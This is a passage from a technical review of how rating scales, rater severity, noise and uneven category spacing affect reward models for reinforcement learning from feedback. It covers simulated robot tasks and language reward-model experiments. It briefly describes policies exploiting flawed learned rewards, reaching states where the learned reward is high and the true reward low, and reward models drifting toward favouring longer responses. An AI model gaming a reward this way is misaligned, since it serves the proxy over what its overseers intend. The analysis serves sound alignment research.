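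The thresholds capture how a rater uses the scale, apart from the rater's severity. On a three-point scale, an output for which $\theta - \delta - \rho$ is 0 gets the middle category 58% of the time if the thresholds are at −1 and 1, and 91% of the time if they are at −3 and 3. Widely spread thresholds therefore describe a rater who avoids the extremes, a habit known as central tendency.

Unlike in ordered probit, the thresholds in this model can be in reverse order, because each one concerns only two neighbouring categories. If the first threshold is 1 and the second is −1, the middle category gets 16% of the ratings and each end category gets 42%, much like the pattern in IntelliAsk.

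Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to OpenAI's summary ratings. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a program that copied the first three sentences of the article. For summaries rated by two people, agreement measured by weighted Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Most raters gave a great many 7s.

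Most of the 15 raters had a severity close to zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also had unusually spread-out thresholds for many of the 19 sources, which indicates central tendency. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish summarise each rater's thresholds by their standard deviation, which shows how spread out the thresholds were but not which steps of the scale were wide. The standard deviation also ignores the order of the thresholds. In the three-point example, it is the same for thresholds at −1 and 1 as for thresholds at 1 and −1, although the first rater favours the middle and the second favours the ends. Rater 10's ratings support the interpretation of central tendency, because they didn't pile up at 7 as most raters' did.

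Correcting for how harsh or lenient the raters were changed the ranking of the systems. By average rating, the best language model was T5, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries of the same kind of article. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked first, ahead of both these models and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that lenient raters had made some systems look good and harsh raters had made others look bad. They point to Rater 10 to explain the change in rank for one of the top two models.

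The new ranking is not necessarily right. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they took on, so a harsh rater would usually have lowered all 19 systems' scores together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each system. Adding 1 to every quality and every severity leaves the formula unchanged, so each fit needs a rule for where zero lies, and comparisons between systems depend on that rule. They tried a joint model with the system as another factor, but the data could not determine its parameters. They describe their results as a proof of concept.

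A better test would check the corrected scores against data not used to fit the model, such as which summaries new raters prefer in direct comparisons. Some reward models, described in a later section, include similar corrections in training, which makes such tests possible.

The model also needs raters to overlap in the outputs they rate. If one group rates outputs that nobody else rates, low ratings could mean either harsh raters or poor outputs. HelpSteer3-Preference has this problem because its two annotation companies labelled different kinds of tasks. Giving both companies a few hundred of the same tasks would have let researchers estimate the difference between them.

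Overlap does not help if raters disagree about what quality is. The Rasch model assumes that each output has a single quality $\theta$ that all raters are trying to report. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked that the four scores for a summary rose and fell together closely enough to support this. Among the psychiatrists, the assumption seems much less likely to hold. The correlation between a response's scores for empathy and for boundaries was 0.90 for Rater B, 0.40 for Rater A and 0.05 for Rater C. If fitted to their ratings, the model would treat Rater C as severe on boundaries and correct for it. But that correction cannot make Rater C's scores measure what Rater A's do, because Rater C was looking for an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while Rater A was judging whether the response sensibly suggested professional help.

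## Simulations in which the true reward is known

Researchers who study human raters can only infer how inaccurate the ratings are. In a simulation, a program replaces the rater. The researcher computes ratings from a known reward, distorts them by a known amount and trains a reward model on the result. They can then use the original reward to measure how good a policy trained with that model is.

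Most of these experiments use simulated robots. In tasks such as Half Cheetah, where a two-legged robot should run forward, the software computes a reward at every time step. Researchers call the sum of these rewards over a stretch of movement its return, and usually count later rewards slightly less. The simulated rater converts the return of a short clip into a rating, so the return serves as the latent quality.

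Each experiment below varies only one or two of noise, binning and spacing, and holds the rest fixed.

### Noise on a ten-point scale

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback on ten control tasks. For the ratings, they collected 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps from policies at different stages of training. They divided the range of returns into ten equally wide bins, numbered 1 to 10. They then trained a regression reward model to predict the ratings and trained a new policy on the model's scores.

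They then added normal noise to the ratings, cut off so that no rating could fall below 1 or rise above 10. Before the cut, the standard deviation is $10\beta$ points, so $\beta = 0.5$ means 5 points, about half the scale. The cut compresses the ends of the scale. If the noise goes onto the finished rating, the average ratings are:

| Rating without noise | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with $\beta = 0.1$ | 7.00 | 7.94 | 8.71 | 9.20 |
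| Average with $\beta = 0.5$ | 5.86 | 6.10 | 6.33 | 6.55 |

The weaker noise distorts the spacing more, because it halves the top step but leaves the step from 7 to 8 almost intact. The stronger noise shrinks every step to a little under a quarter of its size. This is close to an affine transformation, so it hardly changes which policy has the best average. But it makes each rating nearly useless on its own, because ratings of the same clip vary by about 2.5 points while the averages for neighbouring scale points differ by only 0.24. The reward model therefore has to combine evidence from many similar clips.

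The paper also describes the noise as changing the returns before they are binned. Only noise applied before binning can act as dither and reveal differences between returns within a bin.

As the noise increased, the learned rewards correlated less with the true reward. The policies often still did well, though this depended on the task. Noise affected Hopper, a one-legged robot, less than Swimmer. In some cases, moderate noise improved the policy. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise made the reward model rely on clear differences instead of tiny ones.

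Chance is another possible explanation, since the team trained only three policies per noise level. Policies' returns can differ a lot even without rating errors. When the team trained five policies for the Walker2d robot directly on the true reward, final returns ranged from 3,098 to 5,860.

### Scores replaced at random

In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) simulated a rater who sometimes answers at random. Their agent moves around an 8-by-8 grid, where it should collect three coins, reach a goal and avoid a dangerous square. After 50 moves, it receives a single score on a scale with either 4 or 6 levels. The researchers replaced a share of these scores, such as 10%, with levels chosen uniformly at random. In 20 runs of 6,000 episodes, the agent learned more slowly as this share increased.

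The theory predicts this result. On the four-level scale, which runs from 0 to 3, random scores average 1.5. If 10% of scores are random, an average score of $m$ becomes $0.9m + 0.15$. This is an affine transformation, so all policies keep their order and more data makes up for the noise.

Random answers can change which kind of episode has the higher average score if they are more common for one kind than another. Suppose random scores average 1.5 and make up 10% of scores for one kind of episode and 30% for another. An average of 2.4 in the first kind becomes 2.31, while a better average of 2.5 in the second becomes 2.20. The better kind now ranks lower, and collecting more data would not correct this.

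Comparing the two scales doesn't show the effect of binning, because Elahi and colleagues built a separate true reward for each. They also define the true reward as the average score, so spacing distortion can't occur in their simulation.

### A third of the labels changed

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar test with text. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 responses and split them into 300 pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons. In the error-free version, the response with the higher score always won. In the noisy version, it won with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and this changed 33.6% of the labels.

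They used these labels to train much smaller reward models and then selected responses by best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. Their theory sets a limit on how much selection can raise the true reward:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, $D$ is how far the policy may drift from the original model, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly with more draws. The limit is the same with and without noise.

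If drift isn't the constraint, the gain should therefore grow roughly like $\sqrt{\log M}$. Aouad and colleagues fitted this curve to the results for 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the fit by $R^2$, which is 1 when a curve passes through every point. For best-of-n with their smallest reward model, $R^2$ was 0.992 without noise and 0.951 with it. With the next larger model, it was 0.989 without noise and 0.963 with it. They didn't test noise with the largest model.

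A good fit shows that the gain still grows in about the same way, but it doesn't show how much the noise reduces the reward. Even the shape of that growth is slightly uncertain, because a plain logarithm fits the smallest model's noisy results marginally better, at 0.954. The results are also a best case, since the researchers chose n by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do.

If noise does lower the curve, making up the loss with data will take many more comparisons. A 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

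The noise in this experiment is also mild for the number of labels it changes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, most changed labels belong to pairs of nearly equal quality. If all pairs had the same gap in true reward, a gap of 0.68 would result in 33.6% of the labels being changed. The training loss is based on the same formula, so these errors even help the reward model learn the size of the gaps. A rater who regularly overlooks dangerous mistakes could do more harm while changing fewer labels.

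### When more categories made things worse

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of rating categories. Their simulated rater makes no mistakes and divides the range of possible returns into equally wide categories. On the Walker task, with 1,000 ratings, more categories led to better policies, and five or six categories did better than direct comparisons. On the Quadruped task, with 2,000 ratings, two or three categories did better than comparisons, but adding more made the policy worse.

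Error-free ratings in six equal classes contain all the information in ratings with two or three, since merging neighbouring classes recovers the coarser ratings. Lost information therefore can't explain the Quadruped result. The cause must be either how the reward model uses the ratings or chance, although the results are averages over ten runs. White and colleagues suspect that the class boundaries they chose for the simulated rater caused the result.

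Their training loss may also play a part. They rescale the predicted return $R$ to run from 0 to 1 and calculate the probability that a clip belongs to class $i$, whose boundaries are $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$:

$$Q_i \propto \exp\big(-k\,(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})\big)$$

A larger $k$ represents a more consistent rater. The method sets the class boundaries so that predicted returns fall into the classes in the same proportions as the actual ratings. It therefore doesn't assume the rater's classes are equally wide.

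According to the paper, this probability is highest in the middle of a class, so training pulls clips with the same rating toward the same predicted return. This is roughly true of the inner classes, but with five equal classes and $k = 30$, the probability for the lowest class is 76% at its middle and 92% at the bottom of the scale. Training therefore pushes the lowest-rated clips to the bottom of the scale and the highest-rated clips to the top. In both cases, the loss tends to erase differences in predicted return between clips in the same class, even when their true returns differ.

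The paper's finding that too few and too many classes both hurt comes from human ratings, not simulated ones. One of the researchers rated clips of Cheetah with two to eight classes, in three runs for each number. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. The result for two fits the earlier calculation, in which a two-point scale lost far more information than a three-point one. The team says eight did worse because people find it hard to give so many classes a clear meaning and use them consistently. The result for eight is weak evidence, because it rests on one person and three runs.

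### Learning only from the order of ratings

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) proposes Ranked Return Regression, or R4, which ignores the distances between classes. At each training step, R4 picks one clip from every class, adds up the predicted rewards within each clip and ranks the clips by these totals. The loss is the average squared difference between a clip's rank and its class number.

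Suppose the three clips come from classes 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. It has swapped the first and the third, so the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 \approx 0.67$. If it ranks them correctly, the loss is zero, however much the totals differ. Ordinary ranks change in sudden jumps, which gradient descent can't handle, so R4 uses smoothed ranks. Totals of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 might get the ranks 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2.

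Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the ratings contain no errors and the network can represent the true reward, the rewards that minimize the loss are exactly those that place every clip in a higher class above every clip in a lower class. The true reward is always one of them, however unevenly the thresholds are spaced, but many others fit equally well, including some with very different gaps between clips. With robots, fewer rewards fit because each return must be a sum of rewards for single steps. A language reward model gives one score to a whole response, so R4's loss would not determine the gaps between responses.

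In tests with error-free simulated ratings, R4 reached an average return of −19.9 on Reacher, a task in which a robot arm must move its tip to a target, compared with −39.1 for White and colleagues' method. On Half Cheetah, R4 averaged 3,638 and White and colleagues' method 1,746, but each had only five runs, so this difference could be due to chance. Changing the number of rating classes on Reacher had little effect on R4's results but a large effect on those of White and colleagues' method.

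To test noise, the team used a task in which a cart balances a double pendulum. They sorted clips into four classes, then moved a share of them into a neighbouring class, up or down with equal chance. R4 did about as well with 80% of the clips moved as the older method did with 10%.

Even at an 80% error rate, these errors largely cancel out. In the two inner classes, the average rating stays the same. If clips that would leave the scale stay in their original class, the four classes average 0.4, 1, 2 and 2.6 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which preserves their order. According to the team's analysis of noisy ratings, R4 needs only better clips to receive higher ratings on average. Errors that favour some feature of a clip, such as a smooth but useless movement, could break that condition at a much lower rate.

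### People who choose their own scale

Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 with eight people, who rated clips of Reacher, Hopper or both. Each person chose how many classes to use and could add a lower one if a clip was worse than any before it. They used between 4 and 12 classes. The team trained separate reward models for each person, using 100 ratings per task.

| Average final return | R4 | White and colleagues' method |
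|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

R4 therefore also works with the noise and uneven scales of real people, at least in two simple tasks. But each participant had their own reward model, so the study never combined different people's scales. A developer who wants a single reward model for everyone must still decide how a 3 on a four-class scale relates to a 3 on a twelve-class scale.

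The participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. The team takes this as a sign that people care about things the software's reward leaves out. That may be true, since the instructions for Reacher asked participants to favour slow, controlled movements. But the team judges the policies by the software's reward, so any such preference would count as an error.

Some people put only one clip in a class. R4 picks one clip from every class at each step, so it uses that clip every time. One careless rating can therefore affect training as much as all the ratings in a fuller class.

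### Accurate reward models and good policies

Researchers often test a reward model by how well it predicts ratings or preferences it hasn't seen. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Jeremy Tien and colleagues trained reward models that passed this test, predicting new preferences with very few mistakes, but policies trained on them did poorly by the true reward. Noise in the preferences and irrelevant features that happened to correlate with the reward could both make the problem worse. Training led the policies into situations unlike those in the data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

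Metz and colleagues found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward did not reliably predict how well the resulting policy performed. On the Ant task, learned rewards correlated strongly with the true one, but the policies fell well short of the best. On Humanoid, correlations were lower, yet some policies came close to expert level. A reward can train a good policy without closely matching the true reward everywhere, as long as it increases in the directions in which the policy can improve.

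Kharyal and colleagues show in their Cheetah-run results how much the learned reward can differ from the true reward without noise. They measured agreement between the two on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that both rank all clips identically. PEBBLE, SURF and QPA are methods that learn from comparisons.

| Method | Agreement with true reward | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.88 | 464 |
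| SURF | 0.84 | 496 |
| QPA | 0.81 | 502 |
| R4 | 0.60 | 748 |
| White and colleagues' method | 0.02 | 111 |

Among the first four methods, those with lower agreement had better policies. This may be partly because the team measured each method's agreement on clips from that method's own training run, and some sets of clips are easier to rank than others. The last row suggests that agreement still matters when it is close to zero. On the other two tasks with reported agreement, R4 had both the highest agreement and the best policy.

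### What the simulated raters leave out

Side by side, the experiments cover noise well, binning in part and spacing hardly at all.

| Study | Noise | Categories | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metz and colleagues | Several levels | Always 10 | Always equal |
| Elahi and colleagues | Several levels | 4 or 6, with different true rewards | Average score is the true reward |
| Aouad and colleagues | None or Bradley–Terry | Always 2 | One threshold, at zero |
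| White and colleagues | None | Several numbers | Always equal |
| Kharyal and colleagues | Several levels | Several numbers | Uneven in some tests, but never compared with equal |

When a simulated rater divides returns into equal bins, the rating is almost a linear function of the true reward. A regression reward model that treats the steps between ratings as equal is then correct because the simulation was built that way. Its success there can't show that it would also succeed with people, whose steps are uneven.

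The one clear exception is a set of tests in which Kharyal and colleagues collected ratings while the policy was still learning. On the Walker-walk task, their simulated rater started with 16 classes on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eight classes covered the lowest tenth of the scale, so that the rater could tell apart the many poor early attempts. The narrowest class was 10 points wide and the widest was 200. After the first 40 ratings, the rater switched to ten classes, with boundaries at 30, 60, 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, 600 and 800.

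These ten classes could mislead a regression reward model. Suppose a fast walk earns 950 half the time and 20 the other half, when the robot falls, for an average of 485, while a slower walk always earns 350. If the classes are numbered from 0 to 9, the fast walk averages 4.5 and the slow one 5, so the worse policy looks better. With ten classes of equal width, the averages would be 4.5 and 3, which puts the two policies in the right order.

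R4 wouldn't treat the class numbers as distances, but its loss requires only that 950 ranks above 350 and 350 above 20, which is consistent with rewards that favour either way of walking. Kharyal and colleagues didn't run the same tests with equal classes, or train a regression reward model on the uneven ones, so their results don't show what effect the spacing had.

The simulated raters are unrealistic in other ways. All of a simulation's ratings follow the same thresholds at any one time, whereas real people's thresholds differ. The simulated errors are unrelated to length, style or anything else that a policy could learn to exploit. The simulated raters also don't get tired, whereas White and colleagues expect fatigue to make real ratings less consistent over time.

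Metz and colleagues recommend fitting the simulated noise to measurements from people. Researchers could do the same with thresholds, for example by applying the spacing that Kaiser and Lepinteur measured for life satisfaction to a robot's returns. They could then compare the resulting policy with one trained on equal bins, keeping the noise and the number of categories the same.

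## Controlled experiments on language reward models

Software can compute the true reward for a simulated robot, but nobody has a true reward for essays or medical advice. Researchers who test language reward models therefore take a real dataset, change its labels in a known way, and keep the prompts, responses and network the same. Most then measure pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score.

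### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

RewardBench is a common test of this kind. According to Wang and colleagues, it has 2,985 tasks in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each task has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A reward model gets a task right if it scores the chosen response higher. The overall result is the mean of the four category accuracies.

Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it stays the same under any order-preserving transformation of the scores, even a different one for each prompt. The even and uneven scales above both rank outputs of quality −1, 0 and 1 correctly, so a reward model trained on either gets 100% accuracy. However, only the model trained on the uneven scale rewards guessing over the cautious answer.

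Uneven spacing can still lower accuracy indirectly when data are limited. Suppose each learned score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. With the even scale, the reward model misorders neighbouring outputs about 1% of the time. With the uneven scale, it almost never misorders the two better outputs, but it misorders the two worse ones 21% of the time because their scores are only 0.34 apart. A developer who sees the lower accuracy can't tell whether uneven thresholds or noisier raters caused it. Enough data would eliminate the drop in accuracy but wouldn't correct the gaps between scores.

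### Labels swapped at random

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs. Before training, Wu randomly swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of these pairs, but left the labels of the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. Wu did five training runs per swap rate with DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters, and three with Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion.

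| Labels swapped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost by DeBERTa, in points | 0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 17.4 |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Wu also measured the reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. According to a curve fitted to the results, swapping 16.3% of the labels halves DeBERTa's margin, and swapping 32.6% halves Gemma's. Accuracy fell much more slowly than the margin as more labels were swapped.

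The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. If the true score gap between two outputs is $\Delta$ and a share $s$ of labels is swapped, a perfectly fitted model learns the gap $\Delta'$ that satisfies

$$\sigma(\Delta') = s + (1-2s)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

As long as $s$ is below 50%, the better output still wins most of the time, so the order survives. The gaps shrink, however, and large gaps shrink most:

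| True gap | Learned with 10% swapped | Learned with 30% swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 0.84 |

For gaps of 2 to 3, the formula predicts that swapping 15 to 20% of the labels will halve the margin, which fits DeBERTa. Swapping 25% should halve any margin, however small. Gemma's figure is above 25%, so something other than label errors may have kept its margins small even on the original labels, such as training for only one pass through the data. The fitted curve may also be inaccurate, because it is based on only five swap rates.

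Halving every score would be harmless, although Wu treats a halved margin as the loss of half the reward signal. The damage comes from some gaps shrinking proportionally more than others. With 10% of labels swapped, a gap that should be six times as large as another is less than three times as large. Random mistakes alone cause this error, which can't be detected from accuracy or removed by collecting more labels with the same error rate.

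DeBERTa lost some accuracy because the data was limited. Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged, which is fair with 10% of labels swapped. With 30% swapped, the models lost about a quarter of their accuracy above chance. The change in accuracy also doesn't show how many individual judgements changed. With 10% of labels swapped, the reward model ordered 11.3% of test pairs differently from the one trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The swaps didn't cause all of these changes, since two models trained on the same labels with different random seeds would also disagree on some pairs.

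Wu swapped labels without regard to length, yet the reward models relied more on length as the share of swapped labels rose to 30%. The correlation between score and length increased from 0.16 to 0.29. At 50%, where the labels are random, Wu reports a rank correlation of 0.39, but the ordinary correlation, which is comparable with the earlier figures, is 0.15. These models still scored longer responses somewhat higher. Random errors in the labels can therefore become systematic errors in the scores, at least in a small network with limited data.

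The starting labels contained errors too. HH-RLHF's creators agreed with their own annotators on about 63% of pairs. Wu puts the existing error rate at 10 to 15%, but if researchers and annotators make independent errors equally often, 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 25%. Swapping 16.3% of the labels would then raise the error rate to about 33%.

In a further test, Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, while swapping the close ones nearly destroyed it. This is surprising, because mistakes on close pairs should do little harm. However, ordinary raters split almost evenly on a close pair, whereas Wu reversed every close pair in the group, which taught the reward model a consistent wrong rule. That doesn't explain why reversing all the clear pairs did so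 little harm.

An experiment with 50 people led Wu to ask how much label error a reward model tolerates. Participants chose the better of two AI responses. On some trials, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. They objected in only 9% of 200 such trials. Many of their preferences were probably weak, but the remaining 91% isn't a label error rate, because a normal annotation form records the choice when the person makes it and nobody swaps the responses afterwards.

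### Errors in the strength of a preference

Graded comparisons can be wrong about the direction of a preference or about its strength. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested both kinds of error on HelpSteer2's comparisons, which they treated as a seven-level scale from −3 to 3. They changed 25 to 100% of the training labels, either replacing each with a random level or moving it one level up or down by coin flip, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B with a form of ordinal regression. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

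| Labels changed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random level | 0.843 | 0.804 | 0.757 | 0.722 | 0.532 |
| One level up or down | 0.843 | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 0.846 |

A randomly chosen level reverses the direction of a preference three times in seven, so replacing 50% of the labels with random levels reverses about 21% of them and turns another 7% into ties. With these labels, the reward model lost a quarter of its lead over chance, about as much as DeBERTa lost with 30% of labels swapped. HelpSteer2 has fewer than 9,000 training pairs, so there are fewer correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

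Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance with 25% random labels matches the original. Accuracy is nearly the same on RM-Bench, another accuracy test (0.655 with random labels against 0.654), but almost four points lower on RewardBench. Chance may account for part of that drop, since the results for one-level moves also vary by nearly four points, in no clear order.

They call the one-level moves "systematic shift noise" and present them as a model of annotators who consistently over- or underestimate the strength of a preference. But each move is equally likely to go up or down, so the moves mostly cancel out and amount to random noise. The exception is a slight compression at the ends of the scale, where a 3 can only stay or fall. The moves also never reverse a preference, since "slightly better" becomes either a tie or "better". Accuracy should therefore hardly fall, even when every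 label is changed.

The experiment therefore doesn't support Afsharrad and colleagues' conclusion that learned thresholds absorb systematic bias. Testing that would require changing labels consistently, for example by recording every "better" as "much better". They also checked how well the reward model predicted the original grades of new pairs, and found little change when labels were moved by one level. Unlike accuracy, this measure depends on the strength of a preference, so it could have revealed a spacing error if the altered labels had contained one.

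### Six levels of Bradley–Terry noise

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, simulated annotation errors that were more likely when two responses had similar rewards. They used an existing reward model as the annotator and took its scores as the true reward $r$. The simulated annotator labelled a pair correctly with probability $\sigma(\beta\,|r_1-r_2|)$, so a smaller $\beta$ means more errors. They tested six values of $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10, which gave error rates from 38% down to 5%, and trained on 40,000 comparisons each time.

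The experiments compared Bradley–Terry training with a simpler classifier that sees one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's predicted log-odds of winning serve as its reward score. The evaluation measured the true reward of the response that each model scored highest out of 500. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell more than the classifier's as errors increased.

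With this kind of noise, a perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model learns the gap $\beta(r_1-r_2)$. Changing $\beta$ from 10 to 0.5 makes every gap 20 times smaller but keeps their relative sizes correct. Wu's uniform swaps don't preserve the relative sizes. An error rate of 10% can therefore distort the spacing badly or not at all, depending on which pairs are mislabeled.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only "order consistency", meaning scores that put outputs in the right order. On this view, any monotone transformation of the true reward is good enough, because it "won't affect optimization results". As shown earlier, this is correct for best-of-n but not for training that has to trade some outputs against others. Their experiments used best-of-500, partly because training a policy for each of more than 12,000 runs would have required too many resources. The results therefore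 can't reveal harm from wrong gaps between scores.

Their theory does cover errors in the score gap. They calculate these by dividing the error in the predicted preference probability by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is close to the true probability. An error of one percentage point changes the gap by about 0.04 when people split evenly, but by about 0.21 when 95% of them agree. A reward model can therefore predict preferences quite accurately and still be far off on large differences in quality.

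Sun and colleagues also tested pairing responses to different prompts, instead of the usual pairs that answer the same prompt. This produced better reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were close in quality. The gain more likely came from larger differences within pairs, which the simulated annotator labels more reliably, than from fixing the offsets that Bradley–Terry training otherwise leaves free, since those offsets don't affect best-of-500. A reward model can easily compare a poem with tax advice, but people may find such comparisons hard and make more mistakes.

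### Finer labels with no spacing error

For Llama 3, Meta collected four grades of preference but treated the top two as the same and dropped the rest, according to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They propose a loss that keeps every grade. It assigns each label a number $z$ between 0 and 1, which stands for the share of people who prefer the first output:

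$$L = -z\log\sigma(s_1-s_2) - (1-z)\log\sigma(s_2-s_1)$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two scores. When $z=1$, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. A tie has $z=0.5$, and "slightly better" might have $z=0.75$. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(s_1-s_2)$ equals the average label.

Their theory needs one assumption, that the average label for every pair equals the true share of people who prefer the first output. They call this "wisdom of the crowd". Suppose that share is 0.7. If raters can only choose 0 or 1, then 70% of the labels must be 1. If they can also choose 0.5, then 40% of the labels could be 1 and the other 60% could be 0.5. Both sets of labels average 0.7, so with unlimited data they lead to the same reward model.

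Finer labels help because they vary less around that average. In the example, a label's variance is 0.21 with two levels and 0.06 with three. With the levels 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, it can be as low as 0.02. Tossing a weighted coin can turn a finer label into a binary one, so binary labels amount to finer labels with extra noise. Liu and colleagues prove that this extra noise can't reduce, and may increase, the Rademacher complexity of the learning problem, a measure of how easily a model fits random patterns in its training data. Lower complexity gives a tighter limit on the error for new pairs.

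Under their assumption, binning acts like random noise whose effect shrinks with more data, because raters switch between neighbouring labels in the right proportions and this switching acts as dither. A rater who always picked the nearest level would call every pair with a preference probability of 0.7 a tie, and the reward model would learn a reward gap of 0 instead of 0.85.

The assumption also rules out spacing distortion. If annotators say "slightly better" about pairs on which people's preferences split 60 to 40, a developer who codes the label as 0.75 trains the reward model toward a gap of 1.10 when the true gap is 0.41. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This would give the label a definite meaning, but annotators would have to estimate a percentage they can't observe.

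They support the assumption with Francis Galton's report of a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound off the actual weight. But everyone guessed in pounds, whereas raters have no shared unit for "slightly better." If most raters use that label too readily, averaging their answers won't correct the error.

### How much the extra levels help

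To test the theory, Liu and colleagues took about 80,000 comparisons and used a large reward model to calculate a preference probability for each. They then made four sets of labels. Three were sampled with two, three or five levels so that the averages matched those probabilities, and the fourth used the exact probabilities. They trained two small networks five times on each set. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

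| Training labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding the third level, the tie, which is consistent with the earlier calculation of how much variation in quality each scale preserves. On new pairs from the same dataset, the differences were about half a point or less, no larger than the variation between runs.

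Because the researchers sampled the labels to be unbiased, the experiment isolates the effect of coarse labels. It doesn't show that five grades from real annotators would help as much, since the developer would have to guess the probability for each grade. Liu and colleagues use 0.75 for "slightly better" in their suggested instructions but 0.8 for the corresponding level in the experiment, which imply reward gaps of 1.10 and 1.39.

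### Ties improved the gaps more than the accuracy

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and replaced some of the labelled preferences with ties. They measured both accuracy and the loss against the large model's exact probabilities. This loss depends on the size of the score gaps.

| Share of ties | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, loss | 1.04 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
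| Llama, RewardBench accuracy | 76.6% | 76.7% | 75.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemma, loss | 6.48 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemma, RewardBench accuracy | 83.2% | 84.9% | 82.8% | 82.4% |

A reward model that gives every output the same score has a loss of 0.69. Without ties, both networks had a higher loss than this, and Gemma's was nine times as high, even though both ranked more than 90% of new pairs from the same dataset correctly. Their score gaps must have been far too large. If 80% of people prefer one output, a gap of 1.39 minimizes the loss, at 0.50. A gap of 30 in the same direction gives the same accuracy but a loss of 6.

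Replacing a quarter of the preferences with ties cut the loss by two thirds for Llama and nine tenths for Gemma, while RewardBench accuracy rose by 0.1 points for Llama and 1.7 for Gemma. A developer looking only at accuracy would have seen little reason to collect ties. Both a harmless stretch of all the scores and a change in their relative spacing can affect the loss, so the experiment doesn't show which of these the ties corrected. Training on ties alone failed because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every output the same score.

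HelpSteer2-Preference left out the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that keeping them as ties might have helped. But the HelpSteer2-Preference raters had no tie option, so many of those zeros came from disagreement between raters, which may not mean the same thing as raters seeing no difference.

### Fine ratings also describe the rater

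When several people rate the same output, their ratings contain information about the people as well as the output. Kagrecha and colleagues studied how much of this information remains on a coarse scale. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then regrouped the answers into five or two categories. They then tried to predict how 19 of the workers had answered from the answers of up to 18 others.

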